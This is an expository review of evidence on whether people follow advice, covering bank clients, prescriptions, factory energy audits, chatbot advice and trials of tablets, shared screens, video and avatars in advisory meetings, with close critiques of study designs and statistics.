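In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained people posing as clients with different portfolios to financial advisers in the United States. The advisers pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even when the visitor already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. In a bank's records, a real client who ignored this advice would look the same as one who refused good advice.

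High uptake can also mean that clients accept poor terms. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues found that German advisers recommended more expensive funds to women than to men at the same level of risk, and gave women fewer rebates. Women followed 64% of recommendations and men 60%. At the branch bank that Hackethal and colleagues studied, the standard in-house funds typically charged more than 2% a year. Clients who resisted the standard advice paid lower fees, but they were less diversified and took more risk for a similar return.

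These records show no clear link between the quality of advice and whether clients followed it. The brokerage's unbiased recommendations had one of the lowest uptake rates, and advice from a bank selling expensive funds had the highest.

### People who seek advice are different

The brokerage customers who accepted advice were more likely to be men than those who did not. They were also older, richer and more knowledgeable about finance, and had usually been with the brokerage for longer. *Good Financial Advice* reports that customers whose investments had done worst, and who could have gained most from advice, were less likely to accept it.

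This makes simple comparisons misleading. Suppose that 40% of the customers who accept advice would have diversified anyway, because they had already started to worry about their portfolios, compared with only 8% of those who refuse it. After the advice, 50% of those who accepted it have diversified. The advice appears to have added 50 percentage points in a before-and-after comparison and 42 in a comparison with the customers who refused, but it added only 10, because 40% would have diversified without it.

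Field records can also make advice look less useful than it is. People may look for an adviser because they are in difficulty, so good advice could leave them no better off than people who never needed it. *Asking For Help* found little correlation between using advice and sound financial behaviour among Americans with workplace pensions. Useless advice would produce this result, but so would helpful advice that mostly reached people who were doing badly. Timing can instead make advice look more useful than it is, because investors who seek help after an unusually bad year will often have a better one next, whatever the adviser tells them.

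Bhattacharya and colleagues compared how customers' portfolios changed over time, with and without advice. This removes the effect of lasting differences between customers, such as wealth, but not of a customer's decision to sort out their finances, which could lead them both to accept the offer of advice and to diversify. Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases*, compared trades that the same person made with and without advice, and found that advisers made trading performance worse. This removes the effect of differences between people, but not between trades, because a client may ask for help with some kinds of trade and not others.

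The safest comparison is between everyone randomly offered advice, whether or not they accept it, and everyone not offered it. But if 5% accept and the advice raises their diversification by 10 points, the average across everyone offered it rises by only half a point. Detecting such a small change takes a very large sample. Trials avoid much of this dilution if they enroll people who have already agreed to receive advice and randomly vary how advisers deliver it.

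### Prescriptions

Pharmacy records give only a partial view of what patients do with doctors' advice, because they show whether patients collect a drug but not whether they take it. Fischer, Stedman and colleagues followed 195,930 electronic prescriptions in the United States for *Primary Medication Non-Adherence* (2010) and found that patients collected 72% of those for drugs that were new to them. In *Adherence to Long-Term Therapies* (2003), the World Health Organization estimated that patients with chronic illnesses in rich countries follow their treatment only about 50% of the time.

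In *Full Coverage for Preventive Medications after Myocardial Infarction*, Choudhry, Avorn and colleagues (2011) ran an unusually direct test of whether cost affects adherence. They studied insured Americans who had recently had a heart attack, and randomly assigned their health plans either to provide preventive drugs free or to keep the usual charges. Adherence under the usual charges ranged from 36% to 49%, depending on the type of drug, and free drugs raised it by only four to six percentage points.

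Cost therefore explains a small part of the shortfall among these patients, though it probably matters more to people without insurance. Pharmacy data can't separate the other causes, because a patient who doubts the diagnosis, one who forgets to collect a repeat prescription and one who stops because of side effects all leave the same gap in the record. Of the three, only the patient who doubts the diagnosis may be discounting the doctor's advice. The patient with side effects is acting on information the doctor didn't have when writing the prescription.

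### Energy audits of firms

A firm has less reason than a patient to forget a recommendation, and an engineer can estimate what the recommendation would cost. In *Information programs for technology adoption* (2004), Anderson and Newell examined a US government programme in which university teams inspected small and medium-sized factories and recommended ways to save energy. The factories adopted about half of the recommended projects.

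Managers appeared to weigh the figures in the reports. They adopted cheap projects with quick paybacks more often than expensive or slow ones, and their decisions implied that they wanted an annual return of 50% to 100%. Suppose a new compressor costs $10,000 and saves $4,000 a year. A manager who required a 50% return would need savings of roughly $5,000 a year, and would turn the compressor down even if they fully believed the engineer's estimate.

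The factories also responded about 40% more strongly to the initial cost of a project than to the annual savings. Managers may have been discounting the advice, since they can check the cost but the savings are the engineer's forecast. A shortage of cash would have a similar effect. Fleiter, Schleich and Ravivanpong (2012) found some support for both explanations in a German audit programme. High investment costs put firms off even projects they considered profitable, and lack of capital held back larger projects, but the quality of the audit also affected what firms adopted. We can't tell from adoption figures alone how much each cause contributes.

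### Advice from chatbots

The main field evidence on AI advice is people's own reports of what they did. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people representative of the British population. Participants in the advice groups spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter, such as their health or career, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 75% of them later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* adds that the follow-up came two weeks later and the rate was 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations.

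The 75% is close to the bank figures, but nobody checked it against records. Participants could also have counted advice to do things they would have done anyway, such as exercise they had already planned. The trial's random assignment doesn't solve this, because people who received no advice had no recommendation to follow or ignore.

People's behaviour also does not always match their opinion of an AI adviser. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants rated the chatbots highly, and the chatbots offered more facts than the human advisers and more often gave an opinion with reasons, but donations did not differ.

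Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being in both advised and unadvised groups and found that the advice brought no lasting improvement. The advice may have been too general to help, two weeks may have been too short, or people may have followed only the easy suggestions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) similarly found that a month of conversations with an AI designed to build a relationship with the user had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Participants who discussed emotional problems ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Getting people to follow more of a chatbot's advice is therefore not obviously worthwhile in itself.

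In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are more willing to accept a chatbot's advice when it has personal information about them. For five days, 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships. For one group, the model had a summary of an earlier questionnaire about the user. For another, it had notes on previous conversations, and for a third, it had no information about the user. After each session, participants reported how willing they were to take the advice.

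On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the third group, by 0.39 points with the questionnaire and 0.34 with the notes. Willingness rose in all three groups over the week, fastest in the questionnaire group, which had closed about half of the gap by the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a model seems to know them too soon. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model that relied on notes had none on the first day. It had the same instructions to personalise its answers, though, so the instructions may have made the advice less appealing.

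The rise in stated willingness over the week suggests that people warm to an AI adviser as they get used to it. However, Akbulut and colleagues did not track what participants later did in their relationships.

### From partial agreement to all or nothing

People often compromise with the adviser in estimation experiments, but savings bank clients rarely did. Stolper and Walter found that clients carried out only part of the advice in 6.7% of meetings. In the rest, they followed all of it or none, even though a client who half agreed could have invested half the amount. The average of 74% therefore mostly combines complete acceptance and complete refusal, and the same client might follow one recommendation in full and ignore another.

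People can give advice partial weight and still act on it in this way. Suppose the earlier client, who pays 5% into a pension and hears that 8% would be better, needs an afternoon to do the paperwork for a change. The client thinks this is worthwhile only if the right figure is at least 7%. If the client gives the advice a weight of 0.4, they believe the right figure is 6.2% and do nothing. If they give it a weight of 0.7, they believe the right figure is 7.1% and fill in the form.

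The record for the client who does nothing shows a complete refusal, even though the advice changed the client's mind. We can't tell whether discounting or paperwork caused the refusal, because removing either would have led the client to act. If the adviser filled in the form in advance, so that an increase of one percentage point was worth the trouble, the client with a weight of 0.4 would act too. A more persuasive explanation that raised the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise the client's figure to 6.8%, but with the old paperwork the bank's records would stay the same.

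## Prototype trials: tablets and shared screens in face-to-face advice

An adviser who brings a tablet to the meeting could help the pension client by making a more convincing case for 8% and by completing the form before the client leaves. Since about 2010, researchers at the University of Zurich have built a series of such devices for police officers and bank advisers, and tested most of them in short role-played meetings. Clients usually liked the devices, and in two trials they learned more or chose cheaper investments. But these trials didn't record whether anyone later acted on the advice in their own home or with their own money, and one early device seems to have made the meeting worse.

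### A tablet for burglary prevention

Comes and Schwabe (2016), in *How to Diminish Advice Discounting with Mobile Multimedia Interventions*, tried to reduce advice discounting among German householders. Police officers in Germany visit people's homes, often for free, to point out weak doors and windows and recommend improvements. Experts guess that householders use less than 20% of this advice.

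Comes and Schwabe illustrate the problem through an invented householder called Tim, whose parents are worried about break-ins nearby. An officer visits and describes what he would steal, but Tim thinks he owns nothing worth stealing. When the officer suggests a grille over one window, Tim imagines a prison. After half an hour he feels overwhelmed by the number of things to do, and none of them seems urgent. He changes nothing, and a month later burglars break in.

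The researchers built a tablet system, SmartProtector, with a response to each of these reactions. They based the responses on four emotional appeals that Schneider and Kauffeld had described in 2011.

| Tim's reaction | What the officer can show him | Feeling it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| A grille would look like a prison | A photo of his own window, with the grille drawn on | Attraction to the improved house |
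| Burglars won't bother with this house | Videos of successful break-ins through weak doors and windows | Worry |
| There is too much to do | A chart of the tasks, arranged by time and priority | Confidence |
| There is no hurry | Subsidies with a deadline or a limited number of places | Fear of missing out |

The officer also uses the tablet to photograph weak points during the tour of the house and to go through solutions at the table afterwards. The system then emails the results to both people.

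Only the first two appeals mainly address discounting. The photo corrects a misunderstanding of what the officer is recommending, and the videos give Tim a reason to take the threat more seriously. The chart helps someone who already accepts the advice but doesn't know where to start, and a subsidy makes the work cheaper whatever the householder thinks of the officer's judgement. A tablet like this could therefore increase uptake without changing how much weight people give to advice.

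### The trial in the show houses

Comes and Schwabe tested SmartProtector in March 2015 in poorly secured show houses in Mannheim and Frankfurt, with ten experienced police officers and twenty people who played the owners. The researchers told the twenty to imagine being a little worried about recent break-ins in the neighbourhood, and gave them specific wishes, such as high security for the bedrooms.

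Each participant toured two houses with the same randomly assigned officer, one with conversation alone and one with the tablet. Half of the pairs used the tablet on the first visit. The officers had spent a day learning to use the tablet. Afterwards, participants said which visit had motivated them more to carry out the advice, on a scale from 1 (conversation alone, very strongly) to 5 (the tablet, very strongly), with 3 meaning no difference.

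Twelve of the twenty participants found the tablet visit more motivating, seven saw no difference and one preferred conversation alone. The average rating was 3.7. Comes and Schwabe say that twelve times as many people felt motivated with the tablet, but participants only rated which visit motivated them more. The seven who saw no difference may have been highly motivated both times, or not at all.

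Participants also rated how well they could remember the recommendations. Their ratings were about 0.25 points higher for the tablet visit on a five-point scale, but nobody tested their recall.

After their first pair of visits, the officers rated their own ability to motivate people at 4.7 out of 5 with the tablet and 4.4 with conversation alone, a difference that could easily be chance. After the second pair, the gap was 0.6 points, partly because they rated conversation alone lower than before. Comes and Schwabe suggest that the first ratings were so close to the maximum that the officers could only express a larger difference by marking the ordinary visit down.

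### Is the preference real?

The simplest way to check whether chance could explain the 12–1 split is a sign test, which leaves out the seven people who saw no difference and assumes the other thirteen were each equally likely to choose either option. Their choices could then fall in 2¹³ = 8,192 equally likely ways. In 14 of these, at most one person prefers conversation alone, and in another 14, at most one prefers the tablet. The probability of a split at least this lopsided in either direction is therefore 28/8,192, or about 0.003. The twenty people shared ten officers, so their answers weren't completely independent, but chance is still a poor explanation.

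The paper's statistics are less reassuring because they are inconsistent. Comes and Schwabe report a t value (the average difference divided by its standard error) of 1.73 with 19 degrees of freedom and a probability below 0.01, but that t value corresponds to a one-sided probability of about 0.05. Since 1.73 is the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, they probably printed the threshold instead of the result. The same number appears in the comparison of the officers' ratings.

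The reported answers allow a rough estimate of the correct t value. For example, three ratings of 5, nine of 4, seven of 3 and one of 2 average 3.7, with a standard error of about 0.18. That gives a t value of 0.7/0.18, or about 3.9. If the person who answered 2 had answered 1, and one more person had answered 5 rather than 4, the t value would be about 3.2. Either value gives a probability below 0.01, so the conclusion about motivation holds despite the misprint.

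Comes and Schwabe say the memory result passed the 5% significance threshold, but the printed t value, 1.69 with 18 degrees of freedom, falls just short of it.

### Other reasons to prefer the tablet

People may have preferred the tablet visit partly because it was new. This is less of a problem than usual because a household might receive only one security visit in many years, so the device could be new to almost every client. The effect would fade as edited photos and videos became an ordinary part of home visits, so any benefit from novelty alone was probably greater in 2015 than it would be now.

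The effect of participants' expectations is harder to rule out. Every participant saw both versions, could tell which one the researchers had built, and then compared the two for those same researchers, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The comparison would have been less obvious if each person had received only one kind of visit.

The role play could have distorted the result in either direction. Comes and Schwabe point out that people care less about a show house than about their own home, so the photos and videos may have had less emotional effect than usual. But it is also easier to feel motivated when you won't have to pay, and someone who has to find €4,000 for new windows may be less impressed by a video.

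The trial also tested several changes together. Besides the four appeals, the tablet visits included on-site photos, a shared record of problems and ready-made solutions. The researchers had encouraged the officers to watch clients' reactions during these visits and respond with a suitable appeal. An officer with the same training, a folder of photographs and a leaflet about subsidies might have done just as well without the tablet. Comes and Schwabe acknowledge that they did not test the design principles separately. Their theory relies partly on Gino and Schweitzer's work on gratitude and anger, which offers little guidance about worry or urgency.

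The most important gap is that the trial could not measure uptake, because no participant owned the house and so none could fit a lock. A field trial would have to assign real households at random to an ordinary visit or a tablet visit and count the improvements some months later. If 20% of households carried out the main recommendation after an ordinary visit and 30% after a tablet visit, the trial would need about 290 households in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Police forces can run randomised trials of this sort of advice, as Durham Constabulary did with the leaflet described in the College of Policing's *Nudging down burglary* (2023).

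### A weight is not an adoption rate

Comes and Schwabe begin by stating that people adopt and use only 20% to 30% of advice on average. They cite Yaniv among others, but Yaniv measured the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their initial opinion toward the advice. An average weight of 0.25 across twenty householders could mean that five adopted the recommendation in full and fifteen ignored it, or that all twenty moved a quarter of the way toward it and none adopted it in full.

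The experts' guess of under 20% has little to do with the laboratory result, though the mistake makes it look like confirmation. Householders can ignore an officer's recommendation because of money, a landlord or a partner who dislikes grilles. None of these reasons applies to a student guessing the date of a battle. The laboratory figure doesn't describe uptake in general either, since German bank clients carried out most of their advisers' recommendations.

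Comes and Schwabe also define discounting as any case in which clients favour their own assessment over the adviser's argument. On that definition, every refusal based on the client's own view is a failure, however good the reason. Suppose a household has a 1% chance each year of a burglary that would cost it €10,000, and better windows costing €5,000 would prevent it. The windows would save an average of €100 a year and take fifty years to pay for themselves. A householder might still buy them for peace of mind, but one who refused would not obviously be discounting good advice.

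Break-in videos could change that householder's mind without improving the decision. A video of a burglar forcing a window in a few seconds is useful evidence about the window, but it doesn't show how often burglars come to that street. A collection of only successful break-ins also leaves out the attempts that failed. An officer who wants clients to judge the advice well could show the video with local burglary figures and the cost of the repair.

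### What officers did on real visits

Both police departments in the trial decided to run a longer pilot. The Zurich group later studied real visits, though it looked mainly at how officers used the technology. Dolata and Schwabe (2018), in *Don't be afraid! Persuasive Practices in the Wild*, studied 24 burglary-prevention visits in which officers had IT support. They found that officers developed new ways of persuading people as they worked the system into their routines. Disagreements about the job also emerged, since an officer whose role is to provide expertise may not want to become a persuader.

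Dolata, Briggs and Schwabe (2025), in *How Persuadee's Psychological States and Traits Shape Digital Persuasion*, found that officers giving burglary-prevention advice didn't always use the system as its designers intended, but adapted its use to the person they were advising. An officer might, for instance, skip the break-in videos with someone who was already frightened.

This flexibility is probably good for clients, and it is one advantage of giving the device to an adviser instead of sending everyone the same video. It also complicates any trial, because if officers show the videos only to sceptical clients, people who saw them could end up doing less to their homes than people who didn't, even if the videos helped. As with offers of financial advice, it is safest to compare everyone assigned to each kind of visit.

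### The tabletop that narrowed the conversation

The group's work with banks started from a different complaint, that clients could not see what their advisers were doing. According to the University of Zurich's *Financial Advisory Service 2.0*, the researchers first surveyed the major Swiss banks, then built devices intended to make advice more transparent. They had few existing tools to improve on, since none of the 37 Swiss providers in one survey gave advisers software designed for use with a client.

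One of the first prototypes was a large touchscreen built into a table, within reach of both adviser and client. Nussbaumer and Matter (2011), in *What You See Is What You (Can) Get?*, designed it to show the stages of the meeting as an interactive map, so that clients could see where they were, what came next and why the adviser was asking each question.

Clients found the advice no more transparent or comprehensible, and the map even seemed to worsen their view of the process. They assumed they could discuss with the adviser only the topics the system covered.

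This matters for discounting because clients often know things the adviser doesn't. If the pension client sees a screen with boxes for salary, age and contributions but none for debts, the client may conclude that the credit card debt is irrelevant. The adviser then makes a clear recommendation of 8%, which is wrong because it doesn't account for the debt. Without the screen, the client might have mentioned the debt in passing.

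Shared screens don't always have this effect. The group's later tabletop systems let client and adviser take the steps in any order. *Designing for Cost Transparency in Investment Advisory Service Encounters* (Nussbaumer, Matter and colleagues, 2012) reports that these systems beat pen and paper on perceived transparency, trustworthiness and satisfaction. The first tabletop's map may therefore have caused more of the problem than its screen did.

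### Putting the costs on the table

Nussbaumer and colleagues then tested whether a tabletop could help clients see what their investments would cost. Swiss banks usually offered the meeting for free and recovered the expense through charges on the products.

Twelve people, nine of them students, played clients with 200,000 Swiss francs to invest. Each chose three funds with help from a professional adviser, each time picking between an actively managed fund and a cheaper, passively managed one with similar aims. Each client had two sessions of up to 20 minutes, with a different adviser each time. Both sessions used a tabletop, but it displayed the charges for each fund and the running total for the portfolio in only one of them.

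| | Costs not displayed | Costs displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the session (out of 7) | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Satisfaction with the adviser (out of 7) | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Actively managed funds chosen | 64% | 28% |
| Average portfolio costs (francs) | 6,395 | 3,578 |
| Willingness to pay for the advice (francs, without one extreme answer) | 366 | 711 |

This trial is more informative than most because it recorded what clients chose. The two funds in each pair had similar aims, so the lower charges were a real advantage. Clients were also willing to pay about 345 francs more for advice that saved them about 2,800 francs in costs, which should interest banks that fear losing money by disclosing charges.

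But the advisers' instructions also differed between the sessions. When the screen showed no costs, the researchers had told advisers to avoid discussing them and to try to sell actively managed funds. When it showed costs, advisers had to make sure that clients understood them and knew that costs reduced returns. Clients who gave their adviser the same weight both times would therefore have ended up with cheaper funds when costs were shown, because the adviser had stopped pushing expensive ones.

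To find out whether the display helps clients judge advice or makes them trust it more, a trial would need some advisers to recommend expensive funds while the charges were on the screen. If clients still chose the cheaper funds, the display would have helped them reject bad advice. That would be better than a general increase in trust, and it is the result regulators should want to know about.

The interviews do suggest that clients need some help of this kind. Most clients who started with the session that left out costs said they hadn't noticed the adviser withholding anything until they saw the other version. Asking clients whether their adviser is transparent may therefore fail to reveal what the adviser has left out.

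### Teaching clients during the meeting

A client who understands investments has a better chance of telling good advice from bad. Advisers can explain investments in conversation, but both sides may have reasons to cut this short. Jungermann and Belting describe meetings in which the adviser pretends to explain, the client pretends to understand, and neither loses face. When the Zurich group interviewed 11 bank advisers, it found no formal way of checking what clients knew. Many advisers just asked the client, and some said they hoped the client had made an informed decision.

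Heinrich and Schwabe (2017), in *Facilitating Informed Decision-Making in Financial Service Encounters*, put short simulations on a 27-inch touchscreen for advisers and clients to use together. At each decision about a savings plan, a button opened a simulation of the relevant idea. The client could change the numbers and watch the results, with the adviser there to help, and then return to the decision.

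One simulation dealt with regular investing. Suppose a share costs 10 francs in the first month and 30 in the second. Someone who spends 300 francs each month gets 30 shares and then 10, for an average price of 15 francs, while someone who buys 20 shares each month pays an average of 20. The bank used this effect in its brochures to recommend investing a fixed sum each month. But a client who invested all 600 francs in the first month would have got 60 shares. If the prices had come in the opposite order, investing everything in the first month would have bought only 20. By trying different prices, clients could find out when the bank's suggestion was good advice.

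The trial involved 36 students and 12 professional advisers. Each student had one ordinary meeting and one using the touchscreen, each with a different adviser and on a different topic. Students answered eight questions about the topic before and after each meeting to test their knowledge. On average, they answered 0.78 more questions correctly after the ordinary meeting and 1.72 more after the touchscreen meeting.

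With the device, the students therefore learned roughly one more answer out of eight. The evidence for this difference is moderate. Heinrich and Schwabe report a one-sided p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test, which also allows for the device being worse, would give about 0.056. They measured knowledge straight after the meetings, so the students may have forgotten some of it within weeks. They also didn't test whether students who learned more chose better savings plans.

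Clients learned more in the meeting with the touchscreen but were no more satisfied with it. They rated their satisfaction at 3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.77 after the ordinary meeting, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers who measured only satisfaction would have concluded that the simulations had no effect. In the show houses, Comes and Schwabe collected mostly ratings and didn't test knowledge, so we can't tell from the two trials whether the same device would both motivate and teach clients.

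Some students were suspicious of the simulations and said that a bank could use them to teach clients things that weren't true. This worry is reasonable, because using a simulation feels like finding something out for oneself. A bank whose simulation included only rising prices could lead every client to conclude that they should invest everything immediately. However, an independent body could check a simulation's assumptions much more easily than it could check what advisers say in thousands of private conversations.

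### Rapport and the return to paper

Some of Heinrich and Schwabe's students also felt that without the touchscreen, the conversation was better and advisers could make a more professional impression. Advisers had similar concerns about earlier systems, in which large screens tended to dominate the space between the two people and software with fixed steps made conversations unnatural. The University of Zurich's list of publications includes a 2014 study by Heinrich and colleagues on how to let advisers build a relationship with clients around a tabletop, and a 2015 study whose title describes clients and advisers as coerced into completeness.

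Forms on a shared screen can make clients suspicious. An adviser who asks about a client's family and writes the answer on a notepad seems to be making conversation. If the same question appears as an empty field on a shared screen, the client can see that the bank is collecting data and may ask why it needs to know. That suspicion could affect how the client treats the advice later, even if it is sound.

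Designers replaced the fixed steps with sets of tools that advisers could use or ignore, but advisers often went back to pen and paper, even though they had to type up their notes after the meeting. Paper needs no time to load, and an adviser can draw on it, turn it round, slide it across the table or put it away.

Later prototypes were meant to keep these advantages. One projected figures and diagrams onto sheets of paper. Clients liked it, but it needed dim lighting, and some advisers worried about competing with it for the client's attention.

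Another prototype used a tablet as a digital notepad for mortgage meetings. The adviser wrote by hand, and software recognised common abbreviations and copied the figures into the client's file. When discussing the mortgage, the adviser could turn part of the display towards the client and change the income, savings or interest rate while both watched.

In a trial with eight bank advisers and 24 people playing clients, clients rated their satisfaction with the advice about 16% higher with a tablet than with pen and paper. The tablet did not seem to harm the quality of the conversation, which clients rated about 4% higher on average. Some clients had expected the tablet to be a distraction and were surprised that it wasn't, although a few still preferred paper. As in the other trials, the purchases were imaginary, and nobody checked whether clients made better decisions.

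Recordings of the meetings suggest why the notepad helped. With pen and paper, the adviser stopped talking to work out a mortgage on a calculator while the client waited. Clients were reluctant to ask for another calculation because they could see how much trouble it was. The tablet made the meeting more interactive because the adviser could show a new result immediately, so clients asked what would happen if one partner worked part-time or interest rates went up.

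### When to bring out the screen

A screen seems to help most when the conversation would otherwise stop, or when something is easier to show than to describe. Examples include calculating a second mortgage, adding up the charges on three funds, and showing a client a grille on their own window. The client and adviser can look at the same thing and disagree about it, which can also help the adviser learn what the client is worried about.

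A shared screen tends to get in the way when the adviser is still finding out what the client needs. A checklist can remind the adviser to ask about debts, but it works better in the adviser's notes than on a shared screen, where it appears to limit what the client can discuss. Some disruption at the start is probably unavoidable, since both people need time to get used to a device before it makes their conversation livelier. In a 20-minute meeting, the time spent adjusting could offset much of the benefit.

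AI systems now let advisers keep notes without a screen on the table. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes Debrief, a tool at the bank Morgan Stanley that turns a client meeting into notes, a list of tasks and a draft follow-up email. The tool is expected to let advisers pay more attention to the conversation. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about attention and is not supported by any measured effect on rapport or uptake of advice.

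With automatic notes, clients also lose the chance that the better prototypes gave them to correct mistakes before hearing the recommendation. On a shared screen, a client can see that the adviser has written down the wrong salary or left out a debt. With a recording, the client might not see the mistake until the follow-up email arrives, if the email mentions it at all. An adviser could avoid this by showing the client the notes for a minute before recommending anything.

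## Laboratory comparisons: text, voice, video and conversation

The prototype trials usually changed the device, the content and the adviser's instructions together, so they can't isolate the effect of the medium. In a laboratory, researchers can give everyone the same advice and vary only the medium. People in these experiments tend to prefer video to text and conversation to reading, but there is little evidence that video helps them recognise good advice. The evidence that conversation makes a message more influential comes mainly from studies of political persuasion.

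### A quiz with two advisers

*Rich Media, Poor Judgement?*, by Riegelsberger, Sasse and McCarthy, reports a direct test from the mid-2000s. The 160 participants, mostly in their early twenties, took a quiz modelled on the TV show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* Its 30 questions, such as who won the Turner Prize in 1984, each had four possible answers. People in an earlier test got only 31% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Participants earned between £8 and £15 depending on their score, and the last question was worth an extra £3.

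On each question, participants could ask one of two advisers for help. One adviser always answered in plain text. The other answered by video, by audio, as an avatar (an animated face that moved its lips to a recorded voice) or in text next to a photo. One adviser was an expert who answered correctly 80% of the time, while the other was right 36% of the time. For half the participants, the expert was the plain-text adviser. Nobody told them which adviser was the expert, and they didn't find out their scores until the end, so they had to judge the advisers by how they answered.

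Both advisers were the same woman, recorded before and after training. She chose her own words and sounded more confident when she knew the answer. The text version showed her words without her voice or face, and the letters appeared slowly enough that reading took as long as listening. If a voice or face gives extra clues about who knows the answer, participants should have been better at spotting good advice on video than in text.

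Advice was free, yet only about a third of the participants asked for it on every question. They consulted the expert more than the non-expert in every medium, but they were also drawn to video and audio. When the non-expert was an avatar or had a photo, participants asked her clearly less than half of their questions. When she answered by video or audio, they consulted her about as often as the expert who answered in text.

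This preference could cost a participant money. Someone who follows all the advice they get is 44 percentage points more likely to answer a question correctly if they ask the expert. If the appeal of video leads them to ask the expert about 50% of questions instead of 70%, their accuracy drops by about 9 points, or two to three more wrong answers out of 30.

Participants turned to the expert more often as they received more advice from both advisers. But *Do People Trust Their Eyes More Than Ears?*, a shorter paper on the same experiment by the same researchers, reports that on the final question, where the stakes were highest, more participants than before chose the adviser with a voice, face or photo over the one with plain text. They may have wanted to be especially careful and believed they could judge that adviser better.

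### Measuring whether people follow the right advice

After choosing an adviser, participants still had to decide whether to follow her advice. They followed the expert's advice far more often than the non-expert's, but Riegelsberger and colleagues found no sign that the medium affected how often they did so.

To find out whether participants followed the right advice, the researchers borrowed a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish a real signal from noise. It needs two numbers for each person: H, the share of correct advice that they follow, and F, the share of wrong advice that they follow. These give one point on a graph, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis. A curve then runs from the bottom left corner through the point to the top right corner, and the area under it is the person's sensitivity. If the curve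 consists of two straight lines, the area is:

sensitivity = (1 + H − F) / 2

Someone who follows 90% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice scores 0.8. Someone who follows all advice, ignores all of it or decides by tossing a coin scores 0.5, because H and F are equal in each case. A medium that makes people follow correct and wrong advice more often by the same amount therefore doesn't raise their sensitivity. Sensitivity rises only if the gap between H and F widens.

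The formula is also the average of two shares, the share of correct advice a person follows and the share of wrong advice they reject. Schemmer and colleagues' two rates of appropriate reliance use the same idea, but they also account for what people thought before they heard the advice. The quiz did not record first answers, so someone who already knew the answer counts as having followed correct advice.

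Sensitivity to the expert's advice was above 0.5 in every medium, and no other medium produced significantly higher sensitivity than plain text. Participants could not tell the non-expert's right answers from her wrong ones in any medium. Riegelsberger and colleagues conclude that most of the useful clues were in the adviser's words and that her voice and face added little.

This is better evidence against a large benefit from video than against a small one, because the scores were coarse and each group had only 20 people. The expert gave only six wrong answers, and participants heard her answers only to the questions they consulted her on. Someone who consulted her on 15 questions would have heard about three wrong answers, so their F could only be 0, a third, two-thirds or 1.

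The participants themselves thought video helped. They said seeing or hearing the adviser made it easier to tell when she was certain, and they trusted the video adviser more than the text adviser regardless of which one was the expert. One participant said she chose the video adviser more often because she could watch the adviser's expressions and guess when the adviser was right. People who think this way may skip better advice in text. Riegelsberger and colleagues give the example of someone who watches only the videos on a health website.

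### Avatars and robots

Participants consulted an expert avatar less than they consulted the experts in audio, video or text with a photo. One said, "Katy didn't seem real so I stopped picking her for advice." The avatar used the same soundtrack as the audio adviser, so its unconvincing face seems to have cancelled out the appeal of the voice.

In *A Comparison of Avatar-, Video-, and Robot-Mediated Interaction*, Pan and Steed (2016) ran a similar quiz with life-sized advisers. Each of the 24 participants had an expert and a non-expert adviser, who appeared in two of three forms: a projected video, a projected avatar or a humanoid robot standing in the room. All three forms used recordings of the same woman's voice. The expert was right 93% of the time and the non-expert 36%. Participants won chocolates for correct answers.

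Overall, participants took about 62% of their questions to the expert. They identified her when she appeared as a robot or on video, but showed no clear preference for her when she appeared as an avatar. One participant reasoned that a robot must be intelligent, although the robot was only playing back a person's recorded answers.

Each version of the experiment had only four people, so the similar results for the robot and the video don't establish that the two are equally good. The bias against the avatar is more credible because it also appeared in the larger quiz. But this bias affected whom people asked for advice. Pan and Steed did not report whether people followed the avatar's advice less once they had heard it, and there was no sign in the larger quiz that people did.

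Both avatars came from ready-made animation software, and the researchers warn that people may react differently to better ones. A convincing avatar might avoid the penalty, but it could then, like video, attract people to an adviser without helping them judge whether the adviser is right.

### Longer and more confident explanations

Advisers who write can also choose how much to explain and how sure to sound. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) tested both choices in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (a decision support system, or software that helps people make decisions). They gave 116 business students in Turkey 30 charts of what looked like real share prices. Each chart came with a computer's forecast of next week's price, a range that should contain the price 95% of the time, and a written explanation. Students could accept the forecasts or change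 them.

Short explanations were about a line long, and long ones were four or five lines. Confident explanations used words such as "definitely", and tentative ones used words such as "probably".

| Explanation | Price forecasts changed | Ranges changed | Average change in width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, tentative | 42% | 51% | 15.9% |
| Short, confident | 42% | 57% | 16.0% |
| Long, tentative | 45% | 56% | 16.9% |
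| Long, confident | 41% | 54% | 13.7% |

Gönül and colleagues expected students to accept more forecasts when the explanation was long or confident, but the results supported neither prediction. The explanations made no detectable difference to the price forecasts. For the ranges, only the combination of length and confidence seemed to matter. Students changed the ranges least often after short, tentative explanations, but they made the smallest changes on average after long, confident ones.

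Even these differences are less certain than they look, because the analysis treats the students' 3,480 decisions as if each came from a different person, although every student made 30 of them. A few students who tended to change every decision could have shifted their group's average.

Students were much more likely to accept a forecast if they found its explanation useful. The researchers asked 47 of them to rate every explanation. These students changed 55% of the price forecasts when they thought the explanation was misleading, 41% when they thought it had no real value and 27% when they thought it was helpful. Students who already agreed with a forecast were probably more inclined to call its explanation helpful, so we can't conclude from these ratings that useful explanations persuade people.

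Every forecast came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation is better than none. Higher acceptance also wouldn't always be an improvement, since some displays make people accept more of an AI system's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

### Trying out an investment

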